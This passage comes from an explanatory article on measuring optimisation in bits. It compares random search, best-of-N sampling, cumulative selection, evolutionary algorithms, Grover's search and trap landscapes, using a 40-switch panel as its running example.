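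On the panel, the median best result from 1,024 tries is 30 switches right. With a million tries, it is 35, and with a billion, 38.

### Best-of-N sampling and KL divergence

Developers of language models use the same procedure under the name best-of-*N* sampling. A model generates *N* answers to a prompt, a scoring function rates them, and the system returns the one with the highest rating. Researchers often describe the strength of this selection by the KL divergence between the distribution of returned answers and the model's original distribution. The usual formula is

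KL divergence = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*,

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). For *N* = 1,024, this comes to 5.9 nats or 8.6 bits, which is 2.3 bits less than the expected optimisation power.

To derive the formula, let *u* be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-*N* sampling makes that answer *N* × *u*<sup>*N* − 1</sup> times as likely as it was originally. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this result in a general setting. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, or ln *N* plus *N* − 1 times the average of ln *u*. Since ln *u* averages −1/*N* for the best of *N* answers, the divergence is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

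| Tries | Expected optimisation power, bits | KL divergence, bits | Gap, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 10.8 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 2.3 |

Most of the gap between average optimisation power and KL divergence is due to luck. A single unselected draw has 1.44 bits of optimisation power on average, but its KL divergence is zero because it follows exactly the original distribution. The same average gap of 1.44 bits appears if a searcher draws at random from a fixed target set. The KL divergence is then the number of bits for the set as a whole, while the outcome usually has more bits because it is better than the worst outcome in the set.

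The remaining 0.8 bits or so come from the shape of the distribution. A strict cutoff with a KL divergence of 8.6 bits would return a random answer from the best 1 in 377, making each of those answers 377 times as likely as before. Best-of-1,024 sampling sometimes returns an answer from outside the best 1 in 377, but it makes the very best answers 1,024 times as likely. It therefore returns the highest-ranked answers more often than the cutoff does, and those answers count for the most bits.

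Win rates show the same difference. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the best of *N* answers beats a new answer from the original model with probability *N*/(*N* + 1). The new answer is equally likely to hold any rank among the *N* + 1 answers, so it ranks first with probability 1/(*N* + 1). For *N* = 1,024, the selected answer loses one comparison in 1,025. An answer drawn at random from the best 1 in 377 loses one in 754, because it can lose only to a new answer from the same group, and then only half the time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also uses this symmetry to analyse win rates.

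*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many answers the model samples, selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a KL divergence of one bit, while the formula grows without limit. Ties can make the error just as large. On the pass-or-fail panel, 1,024 tries almost never include the correct setting, so selection nearly always picks an arbitrary wrong one. The distribution hardly changes, although the formula gives 8.6 bits.

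The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among its *N* samples. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2*N*(*N* − 1)δ nats if answers have different scores and none has a probability above δ. With δ at one in a billion and *N* at 1,024, this bound is about 0.002 nats. Long answers from a language model usually have far smaller probabilities, which is why *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* treats the formula as almost exact for them. The formula can be badly wrong for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. For these, Beirami and colleagues offer another estimate, based on the probability of the selected answer. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this estimate is never below the true value on average. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with the conjecture.

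More recent work extends these bounds to a softer version of the method, which chooses among the *N* candidates at random but gives those with higher scores a better chance. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives an estimate that is computed from those chances alone and whose average is an upper bound on the KL divergence. This average exceeds the divergence in the limit of infinitely many draws by at most one bit. If the method always picks the top candidate, it is ordinary best-of-*N* sampling and the estimate is log<sub>2</sub> *N*, or 10 bits for *N* = 1,024, so the older formula is still the tighter bound there.

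### From rank to quality

Since bits measure rank and not quality, how much quality an extra bit buys depends on how quality is distributed in the baseline.

For a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding the average by *z* standard deviations falls roughly as *e*<sup>−*z*²/2</sup>, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. So *z* grows only roughly as the square root of the number of bits. Suppose men's heights follow a normal distribution with an average of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7. About one man in a thousand (10 bits) is at least 197 centimetres tall, about one in a million (20 bits) is at least 208, and about one in a trillion (40 bits) is at least 224.

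Each extra bit therefore doubles the number of tries that pure random search needs, and it improves quality by less than the bit before. The panel follows this pattern because the number of correct switches is close to normally distributed. The first thousand tries raise the score from 20 to about 30, and going from a thousand tries to a million adds only five more.

Other distributions behave differently. If quality itself is exponentially distributed, for example, every bit adds the same amount.

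### Selecting on an imperfect test

So far the searcher could see how good each candidate is, but employers and scientists usually have only an imperfect test of this.

Suppose a test score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. A candidate with a very high score probably has both high quality and a lucky error, so for each standard deviation their score is above the mean, their quality is on average only 0.71 standard deviations above the mean.

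A 20-bit selection picks someone whose score is 4.8 standard deviations above average. Their expected quality is 3.4 standard deviations above average, a level that about one candidate in 2,700 reaches, so the selection yields about 11 bits of true quality. Bits grow roughly as the square of the standard deviations, so selecting with a test of correlation *r* yields a little more than a fraction *r*<sup>2</sup> of the bits as true quality. Here *r*<sup>2</sup> is one half.

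Making up the loss by testing more people would take about 120 billion candidates instead of a million, which is far more people than are alive. To get an expected quality at the 20-bit level, the searcher must find someone who scores 6.7 standard deviations above average, and that takes about 37 bits of selection.

Hiring tests may be much less accurate than this. In a simulation based on published correlations, *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do* finds that eight common selection tests together explain 16.6% of the variation in job-performance ratings, a correlation of about 0.4. At that level, a one-in-a-million score yields only about 5 bits of rated performance. But the benefit of such extreme selection depends on how much one trusts supervisors' ratings, which are themselves imperfect. If only about 30% of the variation in ratings is relevant, as the article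 it discusses proposes, the tests explain 56% of the relevant part, a correlation of about 0.75. The same score then yields 12 bits.

The frequency of large errors matters as well as their typical size. Devroye and Krzyzak report that choosing the candidate with the best noisy score still converges on the best possible result as the number of tries grows, if the probability of large errors falls faster with their size than it would under an exponential distribution. Normally distributed errors meet this condition. If very large errors are more common than that, a single one can decide which candidate looks best, and testing more candidates makes such an error more likely.

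### Where random search is a sensible tool

Pure random search works well when reaching the target takes only a few bits of optimisation. Reaching the best 5% of candidates takes 4.3 bits, and 59 tries are enough to do it with at least 95% probability, however many dimensions the problem has. The result may still be poor, because even the best 5% of a poor set of candidates may all be poor.

The standard example is choosing a machine-learning system's hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that developers fix before training. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012), Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid search, which tests every combination of a few chosen values. They trained neural networks with seven hyperparameters on eight image datasets, on which an earlier study had used grids of about 100 trials each. Eight random trials matched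 or beat those grids. When they added options for preparing the data, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, because many of the new options were harmful. With 64 or more trials, it found better networks than it had in the smaller space.

Random search did so well because only one to four of the seven hyperparameters made much difference on any one set of images, and which ones mattered varied between sets. A grid of nine trials over two hyperparameters tests only three values of each. If only one hyperparameter matters, six of the nine trials are wasted, while nine random trials test nine different values of it. Hyperparameters that don't matter add no bits to the target, so random search needs no extra tries because of them.

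With few trials, the outcome depends heavily on luck. Google's *Quasi-random search*, a page on tuning neural networks, describes an image-classifier experiment in which the best error rate varied much more between searches of 6 trials than between searches of 20. Even with 20, the difference between a lucky and an unlucky search was probably larger than the variation from retraining the same network. A lucky score can also make the wrong candidate look best. Bergstra and Bengio allow for this by averaging the final test results of all the candidates, weighting each by the probability that it is the best.

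The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that random search also makes few assumptions. It needs no slope to follow and can't get stuck on a candidate that merely beats its neighbours. Devroye and Krzyzak describe it as nearly the best method in the worst situations, but say it may be the worst method in favourable ones, such as when the function is smooth and has a single peak. They recommend it as a benchmark for other algorithms and for finding their starting points.

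Methods that learn from earlier tries often beat this benchmark. Brooks (1959), in *A Comparison of Maximum-Seeking Methods*, tested several methods on two-variable problems, and those that used earlier results to choose the next trial did better than those that fixed all trials in advance. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion from a 2020 competition. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Ben Recht and Kevin Jamieson proposed a tougher comparison, mentioned on Google's page, which gives random search twice as many trials as the method being tested. By the waiting-time formula, doubling the trials is worth one bit.

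## How keeping good results lowers the number of tries

A searcher can keep good results by flipping one switch at random on each try and keeping the change unless the score falls. Starting from a panel with 20 of 40 switches right, this takes about 144 tries on average to get all 40 right, compared with 1.1 trillion for pure random search.

### Correcting one switch at a time

With 20 switches wrong, a random flip has a 20 in 40 chance of hitting a wrong one, so the first correction takes two tries on average. With *k* switches wrong, the chance is *k*/40 and the average wait is 40/*k* tries. The searcher undoes any flip that lowers the score, so the number of wrong switches never rises, and the waits add up to

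40/20 + 40/19 + … + 40/1 = 40 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) ≈ 144.

Individual searches vary, with a standard deviation of about 49 tries. Starting with every switch wrong raises the average only to 171.

Pure random search takes longer because all 40 switches must be right in the same try, so the chances of getting each one right multiply. A searcher who keeps each correction can get the switches right at different times, so the total wait is the sum of the waits for each correction. Going from 40 switches to 80, again with half of them wrong at the start, raises this searcher's average number of tries from 144 to 342, while the average for pure random search rises from 1.1 trillion to about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

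| Switches right, at least | Bits | Average tries, pure random search | Average tries, keeping good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.7 | 13 | 11 |
| 30 | 9.8 | 900 | 27 |
| 35 | 20.5 | 1.4 million | 53 |
| 39 | 34.6 | 27 billion | 104 |
| 40 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 144 |

The two methods need almost the same number of tries for an easy target, such as 25 switches right. For harder targets, cumulative selection needs only about three tries per bit, or 3.6 for the full 40 bits. The last switch alone takes 40 tries on average, because nearly every flip hits a switch that is already right. A searcher who worked along the row and tested each switch once would need at most 40 flips.

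### Flipping several switches at once

Computer scientists study a slightly different procedure, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child per generation. On a panel of *n* switches, it copies the current setting and flips each switch in the copy with probability 1/*n*. This flips one switch per try on average, but sometimes none and sometimes several. The copy replaces the original unless it scores lower.

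On the 40-switch panel, the chance of flipping one particular wrong switch and nothing else is 1/40 × (39/40)<sup>39</sup>, or about 1 in 107. On average, each correction therefore takes at most 2.7 times as many tries as it does with single flips, and correcting a panel with 20 wrong switches takes at most 386 tries.

Researchers call the counting score OneMax. It is a linear function, meaning that each switch has its own weight and the score is the total weight of the correct switches. Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm* that the algorithm's average number of tries on any linear function grows no faster than *n* ln *n*. They also showed that only flipping probabilities of the order of 1/*n* can guarantee this. With a probability of one half, every copy is a fresh random setting, so the algorithm does no better than pure random search.

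Unequal weights make the proof much harder. Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each switch outweighs all the lighter ones combined. The algorithm then accepts a change that corrects the heaviest switch and breaks ten others, so the number of correct switches can fall while the score rises. According to *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011), OneMax and this doubling function were easy to analyse, but Droste and colleagues needed a long, highly technical proof to cover every linear function.

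Drift analysis, which He and Yao introduced later, made a simpler proof possible by working from the average progress per try. On the panel, when *k* switches are wrong, a single flip reduces that number by *k*/40 on average. If the number of wrong switches shrinks on average by at least a fraction δ per try, getting from *k* to zero takes at most (1 + ln *k*)/δ tries on average. For 20 wrong switches and δ = 1/40, the limit is 160 tries, not far above the exact average of 144.

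The logarithm in *n* ln *n* comes from the slow search for the last few wrong switches. More elaborate methods can remove it. *Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates* (2019) reports that one genetic algorithm solves OneMax in a number of tries proportional to *n* by adjusting its settings according to its recent success. The same algorithm can't do this with fixed settings.

A different score, LeadingOnes, counts the correct switches before the first wrong one, reading from the left. The baseline probability of getting at least the first *i* switches right is 1 in 2<sup>*i*</sup>, so a score of *i* is worth exactly *i* bits.

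On LeadingOnes, the score rises only when the searcher flips the first wrong switch. With single flips, this happens once in 40 tries on average. Flips further to the right don't affect the score, so the searcher keeps them, and those switches stay random. Half of them are already right when the searcher reaches them. This leaves about 20 waits of 40 tries each, or 800 tries. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm takes about 1,370, because it sometimes corrects the first wrong switch and breaks an earlier one in the same try.

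With single flips, LeadingOnes therefore takes a steady 20 tries per bit. The total number of tries grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>, so a larger panel needs more tries per bit. A panel of 80 switches needs 40 per bit, or 3,200 in total. This growth is still much slower than exponential, although Droste and colleagues also found functions on which the algorithm itself needs exponential time.

### Drawing only better candidates

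*Pure adaptive search in global optimization* (Zabinsky and Smith, 1992) analysed an ideal search, in which every new candidate is better than the last. Pure adaptive search draws its first candidate from the whole space, and each later one at random from the candidates strictly better than the current one.

If there are no ties, each draw is equally likely to land at any rank within the better set. It therefore multiplies the fraction of outcomes still ahead by a random number between 0 and 1. Minus the natural logarithm of such a number averages 1, so each draw adds one nat, or 1.44 bits, on average. Reaching a target of *b* bits takes

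1 + ln(2<sup>*b*</sup>) ≈ 1 + 0.69*b*

draws on average. The extra 1 is there because the search has to cross the threshold, and its final draw usually goes past it. A 40-bit target takes about 29 draws, with a standard deviation of just over 5.

The number of draws also grows only linearly with the number of dimensions. A designer who must set ten quantities, each to within a tenth of its range, needs about 24 draws on average instead of ten billion random tries. Twenty quantities take 47 draws on average.

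Ties change the average number of draws. *Pure adaptive search for finite global optimization* (Zabinsky, Wood and colleagues, 1995) derives exact formulas for spaces with finitely many candidates. For the panel's counting score, these formulas give an average of about 14 draws if each draw must be strictly better than the last. This is fewer than 29 because a strict improvement skips all the settings that tie with the current one. If the search may also draw settings that tie, the average rises to about 114.

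The single-switch searcher's 144 tries are close to that 114. When 39 of the 40 switches are right, 41 settings have at least that many right. A random draw from those 41 finds the correct setting once in 41 tries on average, and flipping a random switch finds it once in 40.

No ordinary searcher can make the ideal draws, because finding the better set is the hard part. The clearest case is the pass-or-fail panel, where the first draw almost certainly misses. The correct setting is then the only better one, so strict pure adaptive search finishes in two draws, but making the second draw requires already knowing the answer. If the search may draw ties, it again needs 1.1 trillion draws. *Pure Adaptive Search in Global Optimization* (Yee, 2003), a set of lecture slides on the 1992 paper, gives a similar example with a flat surface and one small dip.

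A searcher who draws from the whole space and throws away everything that isn't an improvement is doing pure random search. Zabinsky and Smith proved that the records of this search, the tries that beat all earlier ones, follow the same probabilities as the successive draws of pure adaptive search. Pure random search differs only in the failed tries it makes between improvements.

These records become rarer as the search continues. If there are no ties, each of the first *n* tries is equally likely to be the best so far, so try number *n* sets a record with probability 1/*n*. The first thousand tries contain about 7.5 records on average, and the next 999,000 add only 6.9. In the long run, the number of tries needed grows by a factor of about 2.7 per record.

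Making small changes to a good candidate can find a better one in far fewer tries than drawing at random. When 35 of 40 switches are right, a new random setting has about a 1 in 11 million chance of being better, while flipping one randomly chosen switch has a 1 in 8 chance. The saving depends on good settings having other good settings close by, and in some problems they don't.

### Dawkins's phrase

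The program that Dawkins describes in *The Blind Watchmaker* searches for a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, and each can be any of 26 capital letters or a space. There are 27<sup>28</sup> possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>40</sup>, so finding the line takes 133 bits of optimisation power.

The program starts with a random string and makes many copies of it, with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target, however slightly, and copies that one to make the next generation. In the run Dawkins prints, only a few characters match at first. By generation 30 the string is METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, and in generation 43 it matches the target exactly.

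His first version took about half an hour, and a version in a faster programming language took 11 seconds. He estimated that the same computer would need about 10<sup>30</sup> years to find the phrase by single-step selection.

Each of these 43 generations took more than one try, because the program scores every copy in a generation. Dawkins doesn't give the number of copies, but his estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> years implies a speed of roughly 380 strings a second. At that speed, the 11-second run would have scored about 4,000 strings, or nearly 100 per generation. These figures are rough because his estimate is a round number.

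The waiting-time argument gives a similar figure for a simpler program. Suppose each try changes one random character to a different random symbol, and the program keeps the change unless the number of matches falls. When *k* characters are wrong, a try picks one of them with probability *k*/28 and gives it the right symbol with probability 1/26. A random string has about 27 characters wrong, so the search takes 28 × 26 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/27), or about 2,800 tries, which is 21 tries per bit. Each bit takes more tries than on the panel because a wrong character has 26 alternatives and a switch has one.

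The usual objection is that the program has a fixed target, while evolution doesn't compare animals with a finished design and breed from the closest match. Dawkins makes this objection himself in the book and calls the model "misleading in important ways". He says natural selection has no distant goal and selects only for short-term survival or reproductive success.

He offers other programs that don't have this fault. In his biomorph program, a person chooses one figure from a litter of branching figures to breed from. This removes the fixed target, but he accepts that it is still artificial selection. In *Climbing Mount Improbable*, he describes other people's programs that evolve spider webs. They score each web by how many flies it catches, without comparing it to a finished web.

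The objection is a good reason not to treat the phrase program as a model of evolution. It doesn't change the calculation of how many fewer tries are needed, because that requires only a score that ranks partial successes. The number of flies caught can serve as that score, just as resemblance to a phrase does. The program doesn't show whether real organisms face a landscape as smooth as this one.

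### Working in stages

A searcher can also keep a whole population of good candidates. Engineers use such a method, called subset simulation, to estimate the chance of rare failures, and multilevel splitting is a family of closely related methods. On the panel it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 settings at random and score them.
2. Keep the best 100, and make the lowest score among them the new threshold.
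3. Make small random changes to the survivors, rejecting any change that takes a setting below the threshold, until there are 1,000 settings again.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a setting has every switch right.

Keeping the best tenth of candidates at each stage adds 3.3 bits, so reaching 40 bits takes about 12 stages. At 1,000 evaluations per stage, that is about 12,000 evaluations. On the real panel, the search takes about 13 stages because scores are whole numbers, so a threshold can't always select exactly the best tenth.

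This is far more than 144 tries, but the method also measures how rare the target is. Multiplying the fractions that pass each threshold estimates the target set's baseline probability, and therefore its bits. If the samples within each stage were independent, the typical error after 12 stages would be about a third of the probability, or half a bit. Counting successes in pure random draws would take several trillion tries to reach the same accuracy.

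The method's main drawback is that the samples are not independent. A setting one flip away from its parent shares the other 39 switches with it. Most of the 1,000 settings may descend from a few early survivors, so they contain less information than 1,000 independent draws, and the estimate of the bits is less accurate than it looks. The population may also miss good regions that were far from all of those survivors.

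Making more changes between stages reduces this problem but takes more evaluations. Flipping random switches until every switch has been flipped at least once takes 171 flips on average. Doing this for each of 1,000 settings in each of 12 stages would take about 2 million evaluations, which is still far fewer than a trillion. A searcher rarely needs to scramble the survivors this thoroughly, because they are already spread over the better set.

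### How much each try reveals

The two kinds of feedback give the searcher very different amounts of information. A searcher who knows nothing about the right setting needs 40 bits to identify it. Under pass-or-fail feedback, a miss rules out one setting in 1.1 trillion, which provides 1.3 trillionths of a bit. A hit would provide all 40 bits, but it almost never happens. The first try therefore yields about 38 trillionths of a bit on average.

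A score from 0 to 40 has 41 possible values, so it can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 41, or 5.4 bits, and learning 40 bits takes at least 8 scores. Seven are too few because they can come out in only 41<sup>7</sup>, or about 195 billion, different ways, and the searcher has to tell apart 1.1 trillion settings.

A score usually carries less than 5.4 bits of information, because the 41 possible scores aren't equally likely. Most random settings score close to 20, so the score of the first random setting carries about 3.7 bits on average.

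Single flips use even less of the available information. The score can only go up or down by one, so each result carries at most one bit. It carries a full bit when half the switches are wrong. When only one is wrong, the score nearly always falls, so a searcher who remembers only the current setting and its score gets 0.17 bits per flip, which is why the last few corrections take so long.

Each try reveals more if the searcher flips several switches at once. The change in score shows how many switches in the group were wrong, and the searcher can then flip the group back. For four switches, A, B, C and D, three counts are enough to identify the wrong ones. The first count covers A, B and D, the second covers A and C, and the third covers B and C. The sum of the three counts includes A, B and C twice each but D only once, so D is wrong exactly when the sum is odd. The other three then follow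 by subtraction. Once the searcher has the starting score, 30 group tests are enough for the whole panel.

### What an observed bit is worth

Physicist Hugo Touchette and engineer Seth Lloyd proved a general limit on how much a controller can achieve with the information it observes. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they compare two kinds of controller, both of which try to reduce the entropy of a system whose state is uncertain. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the state, and a closed-loop controller observes something about it first. For a closed-loop controller,

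entropy removed ≤ the most any open-loop controller could remove + information observed,

with everything in bits. Their simplest example is a system with two states, like a switch in an unknown position. The controller can flip the switch or leave it alone. Without looking, it can't make the position any more certain. If it observes the position, it can always leave the switch in the position it wants, so one observed bit removes one bit of entropy. Observation would be unnecessary if the controller had a lever that forced the switch on from either position.

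In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd let the sensor in this example give a wrong reading some of the time. If it is wrong one time in ten and both positions are equally likely, it provides 0.53 bits, and the controller removes the same amount.

The same limit applies to the 40 switches. Flipping switches can never turn two different settings into the same one, so an open-loop controller can't remove any entropy. A searcher who starts with no idea which switches are wrong must therefore observe 40 bits to be certain of getting them all right. Since each score carries at most 5.4 bits, this again takes at least 8 scores.

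The proof in the later paper treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. After an observation, the controller acts on a narrower range of possible states, and from there it can remove no more entropy than the best open-loop controller could. On average, the observation has already reduced the uncertainty by the information it contains. Adding the two reductions gives the bound. The open-loop maximum has to be taken over every possible starting distribution, because each observation leaves the controller with a different one.

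The bound limits the total entropy removed, and a single observed bit can add more than one bit to that total. For example, suppose a machine has five switches set by coin toss. It turns all five off if someone enters their exact positions, and otherwise leaves them alone. A controller that sees four of the switches can remove 2.2 bits of entropy, and one that sees all five can remove 5, so the fifth observed bit adds 2.8. The total of 5 bits is still within the bound, which is six bits for five observed bits because an open-loop controller can remove at most one.

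Entropy also doesn't measure whether the result is good. Setting all 40 switches wrong removes as much entropy as setting them all right. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general costs, provided they are convex.

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock, and conjectured that the answer was at most one. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) gives "arbitrarily many" as the answer that came out of the discussion.

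For example, suppose a controller can set a million switches with a single command, but the command works only if it includes the right 50-bit password. The controller has a 1 in 2<sup>50</sup> chance of guessing the password. If it observes the password first, it can put all million switches in any positions, so observing 50 bits gives it control over a million bits.

Observing a one-bit password can also make a large difference. A controller that guesses the password gets its command through half the time, while one that observes it always succeeds. Wentworth measures optimisation by how much an onlooker could learn about a randomly assigned goal from the outcome. On that measure, observing the password raises the controller's optimisation from about half a million bits to a million. The gain would be larger with more switches behind the lock.

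This example doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's bound. Their open-loop maximum includes the case where the password is one the controller already expects, and the controller can then remove a million bits of entropy without observing anything. The bound therefore allows a million bits before counting any observation, so it is nearly useless here even though it holds.

Each observed bit does add at most one bit of optimisation when the baseline is the best that a controller could do without observing it. A controller that can't observe *k* bits can guess them at random and act as if the guess were right. It guesses correctly 1 time in 2<sup>*k*</sup>, so its chance of hitting any target set is at least 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> of what it would have been with the observation. Each observed bit can therefore at most double the best available chance of success. Opening the lock and setting the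 million switches counts as 50 bits measured against the best blind guess, but as a million bits against a baseline in which nobody touches the lock and the switches are random.

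## When keeping good results does not help

The searcher who flips one switch at a time needs only 144 tries because the score rises whenever a flip corrects a switch. If the panel instead reports only pass or fail, every setting except the fully correct one gets the same score. The searcher, who still keeps any flip that doesn't lower the score, therefore keeps them all and moves aimlessly from setting to setting.

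Doerr and Kelley (2024), in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, worked out exactly how long this walk takes. On a panel of *n* switches, the average number of flips it takes to get from *i* switches right to *i* + 1 is

(number of settings with at most *i* right) / (number of ways to choose *i* switches from *n* − 1).

With 39 of 40 switches right, the top number is 2<sup>40</sup> − 1 and the bottom one is 1, so correcting the last switch takes 1.1 trillion flips on average. The searcher has a 1 in 40 chance of correcting it on the next flip. Any other flip makes a correct switch wrong, and because the searcher can't detect the mistake, the number of correct switches usually drifts back to about 20. Starting from 20 right, the search averages 1.13 trillion flips, nearly 3% more than pure random search.

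Keeping only the flips that raise the score is even worse, because the searcher undoes every failed flip and so only ever tests the 40 neighbours of the first setting.

Lowering the pass mark doesn't make the walk faster than pure random search. If 35 correct switches are enough to pass, the walk takes about 2.3 million flips, compared with 1.4 million tries for pure random search and 53 for a searcher who can see the count. Each setting on the walk differs from the last by only one switch, so if one setting is far from the pass mark, the next few are too.

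No other ordinary method does much better. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* that finding a single winner among *N* equally likely candidates takes at least (*N* + 1)/2 tries on average. For the panel, that is 550 billion tries, the same as working through a list. After any number of misses, the untested settings are still equally likely to be right, so it makes no difference which one the searcher tries next.

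Whether a problem is pass-or-fail can depend on the scoring method. Droste and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest routes from one town to all the others. Each candidate is a complete set of routes, and its score is their total length. If a closed road counts as infinitely long and only one set of routes avoids closed roads, every other candidate has the same infinite score. But if the score lists the distance to each town separately, the number of tries needed grows only linearly with the number of towns.

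### What a quantum computer can save

Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, finds one winner among *N* candidates in about (π/4)√*N* checks, as *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm* explains. A 40-bit search takes about 820,000 checks.

A quantum computer can hold all the settings at once, each with a number called an amplitude. The square of a setting's amplitude is the probability of reading out that setting. At first, every amplitude is 1/√*N*. Each check, followed by a fixed operation, raises the right setting's amplitude by about 2/√*N*, and by less as the amplitude approaches 1. The number of checks needed therefore grows in proportion to √*N* instead of *N*.

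This halves the exponent, from 2<sup>*b*</sup> tries to roughly 2<sup>*b*/2</sup>, but the growth is still exponential. Doubling the number of checks gains two bits instead of one. A pass-or-fail panel of 80 switches would need about 860 billion checks, while an ordinary searcher who can see the count needs 342 tries.

Before Grover published his algorithm, Bennett and colleagues had proved that no quantum algorithm can beat √*N* checks by more than a constant factor. The proof in *Early days following Grover's quantum search algorithm* (2017) compares the computer's state after some number of checks with the state it would have reached if the checks had done nothing. The computer can't identify the right setting until these two states are clearly different. Each check can move them apart by only about 1/√*N*, averaged over all the settings that could be the right one.

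Proofs of this kind leave open whether another algorithm could be, say, 10% faster. Zalka ruled this out by showing that Grover's algorithm is exactly optimal. *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (Dohotaru, 2008) gave a simpler proof.

### Passwords checked whole or in parts

A bicycle lock with five wheels of ten digits has 100,000 combinations. A thief who tries them in order needs about 50,000 tries on average, because the lock stays shut until all five digits are right. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs an average of 5.5 tries per wheel, or 27.5 in total. Opening the lock counts as 16.6 bits of optimisation in both cases.

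The same applies to computer passwords. A secure login reveals only whether the whole password is right. A badly written one may compare the characters in order and stop at the first mistake, so an attacker can tell from a slightly slower refusal that more of the opening characters were right.

Many problems fall between these extremes. Suppose the panel has one lamp for each group of switches, and each lamp lights only when its whole group is right. The searcher works on one group at a time, setting its switches by coin toss until the lamp lights, and then leaves that group alone.

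| Switches per lamp | Lamps | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.1 million |
| 40 | 1 | 1.1 trillion |

The number of tries grows exponentially with the size of a group of requirements that must be met in the same try, but only in proportion to the number of groups. A searcher can therefore meet many requirements in a practical number of tries, as long as each group is small.

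### Scores that lead the wrong way

A fitness landscape assigns a quality to every candidate and specifies which candidates are one step apart. On a pass-or-fail panel, the landscape is flat except for one spike. On some other landscapes, steps that improve quality lead away from the best candidate.

A trap function on the panel gives a point for every *wrong* switch, but gives the highest score to the setting with every switch right. The single-switch searcher climbs from 20 wrong to 40 wrong in 144 tries on average and then stops, because any single flip lowers the score. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which flips each switch with probability 1/40, can escape only by flipping all 40 at once, which takes about 10<sup>64</sup> tries on average, far more than pure random search.

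How many bits the stuck searcher has achieved depends on the preference ordering. If settings are ranked by the trap score, only one beats the all-wrong setting, so the searcher has achieved 39 of the 40 bits. If the score is only a guide and the goal is to get every switch right, the searcher has achieved none.

A searcher who knew about this trap could climb to the all-wrong setting and then flip everything. Droste and colleagues analyse a version that prevents this. Its slope leads to the same setting wherever the winner is, so it gives no information about the winner. They prove that even the best method needs (*N* + 1)/2 tries on average on this version, as on the pass-or-fail panel.

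The Jump function's score rises with the number of correct switches until only *m* are wrong, then drops, and reaches its maximum only when all are right. To reach the maximum from there, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm has to flip exactly those *m* switches in one try. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) shows that with *n* switches, the number of tries grows roughly as *n*<sup>*m*</sup>, and that flipping each switch with probability *m*/*n* instead of 1/*n* makes the final jump much faster. For 40 switches, the average waits for this jump are as follows:

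| Gap, in switches | Flipping each with probability 1/40 | Flipping each with probability *m*/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,200 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 163,000 | 42,000 |
| 5 | 248 million | 3.5 million |
| 8 | 15 trillion | 490 million |

If the search flips each switch with the usual probability of 1/40, a gap of eight switches makes cumulative selection slower than pure random search. The best probability depends on the width of the gap, which the searcher usually doesn't know, and a wrong guess can make the search much slower. Doerr and colleagues therefore pick a new probability at random for each try, usually small but fairly regularly large. In their tests with a gap of eight and between 20 and 150 switches, this method was at least 2,000 times as fast as the standard one.

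Combining two stuck settings can also help. Suppose each has eight wrong switches, in different places, so the two disagree on 16 switches. A child that takes each of these 16 from a randomly chosen parent has a 1 in 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536) chance of getting them all right. This works only if the population still contains settings with different mistakes.

The biochemist Michael Behe argued in 1996 that living things contain gaps of this kind. He illustrated this with a mousetrap, which catches no mice if any of its five parts is missing. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, replies that Behe gives too little weight to duplicated genes and to parts that first evolved for a different use. An incomplete structure that is useless for its present function may have been useful for an earlier one, so there may have been a slope where Behe sees a gap.

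### Rugged landscapes

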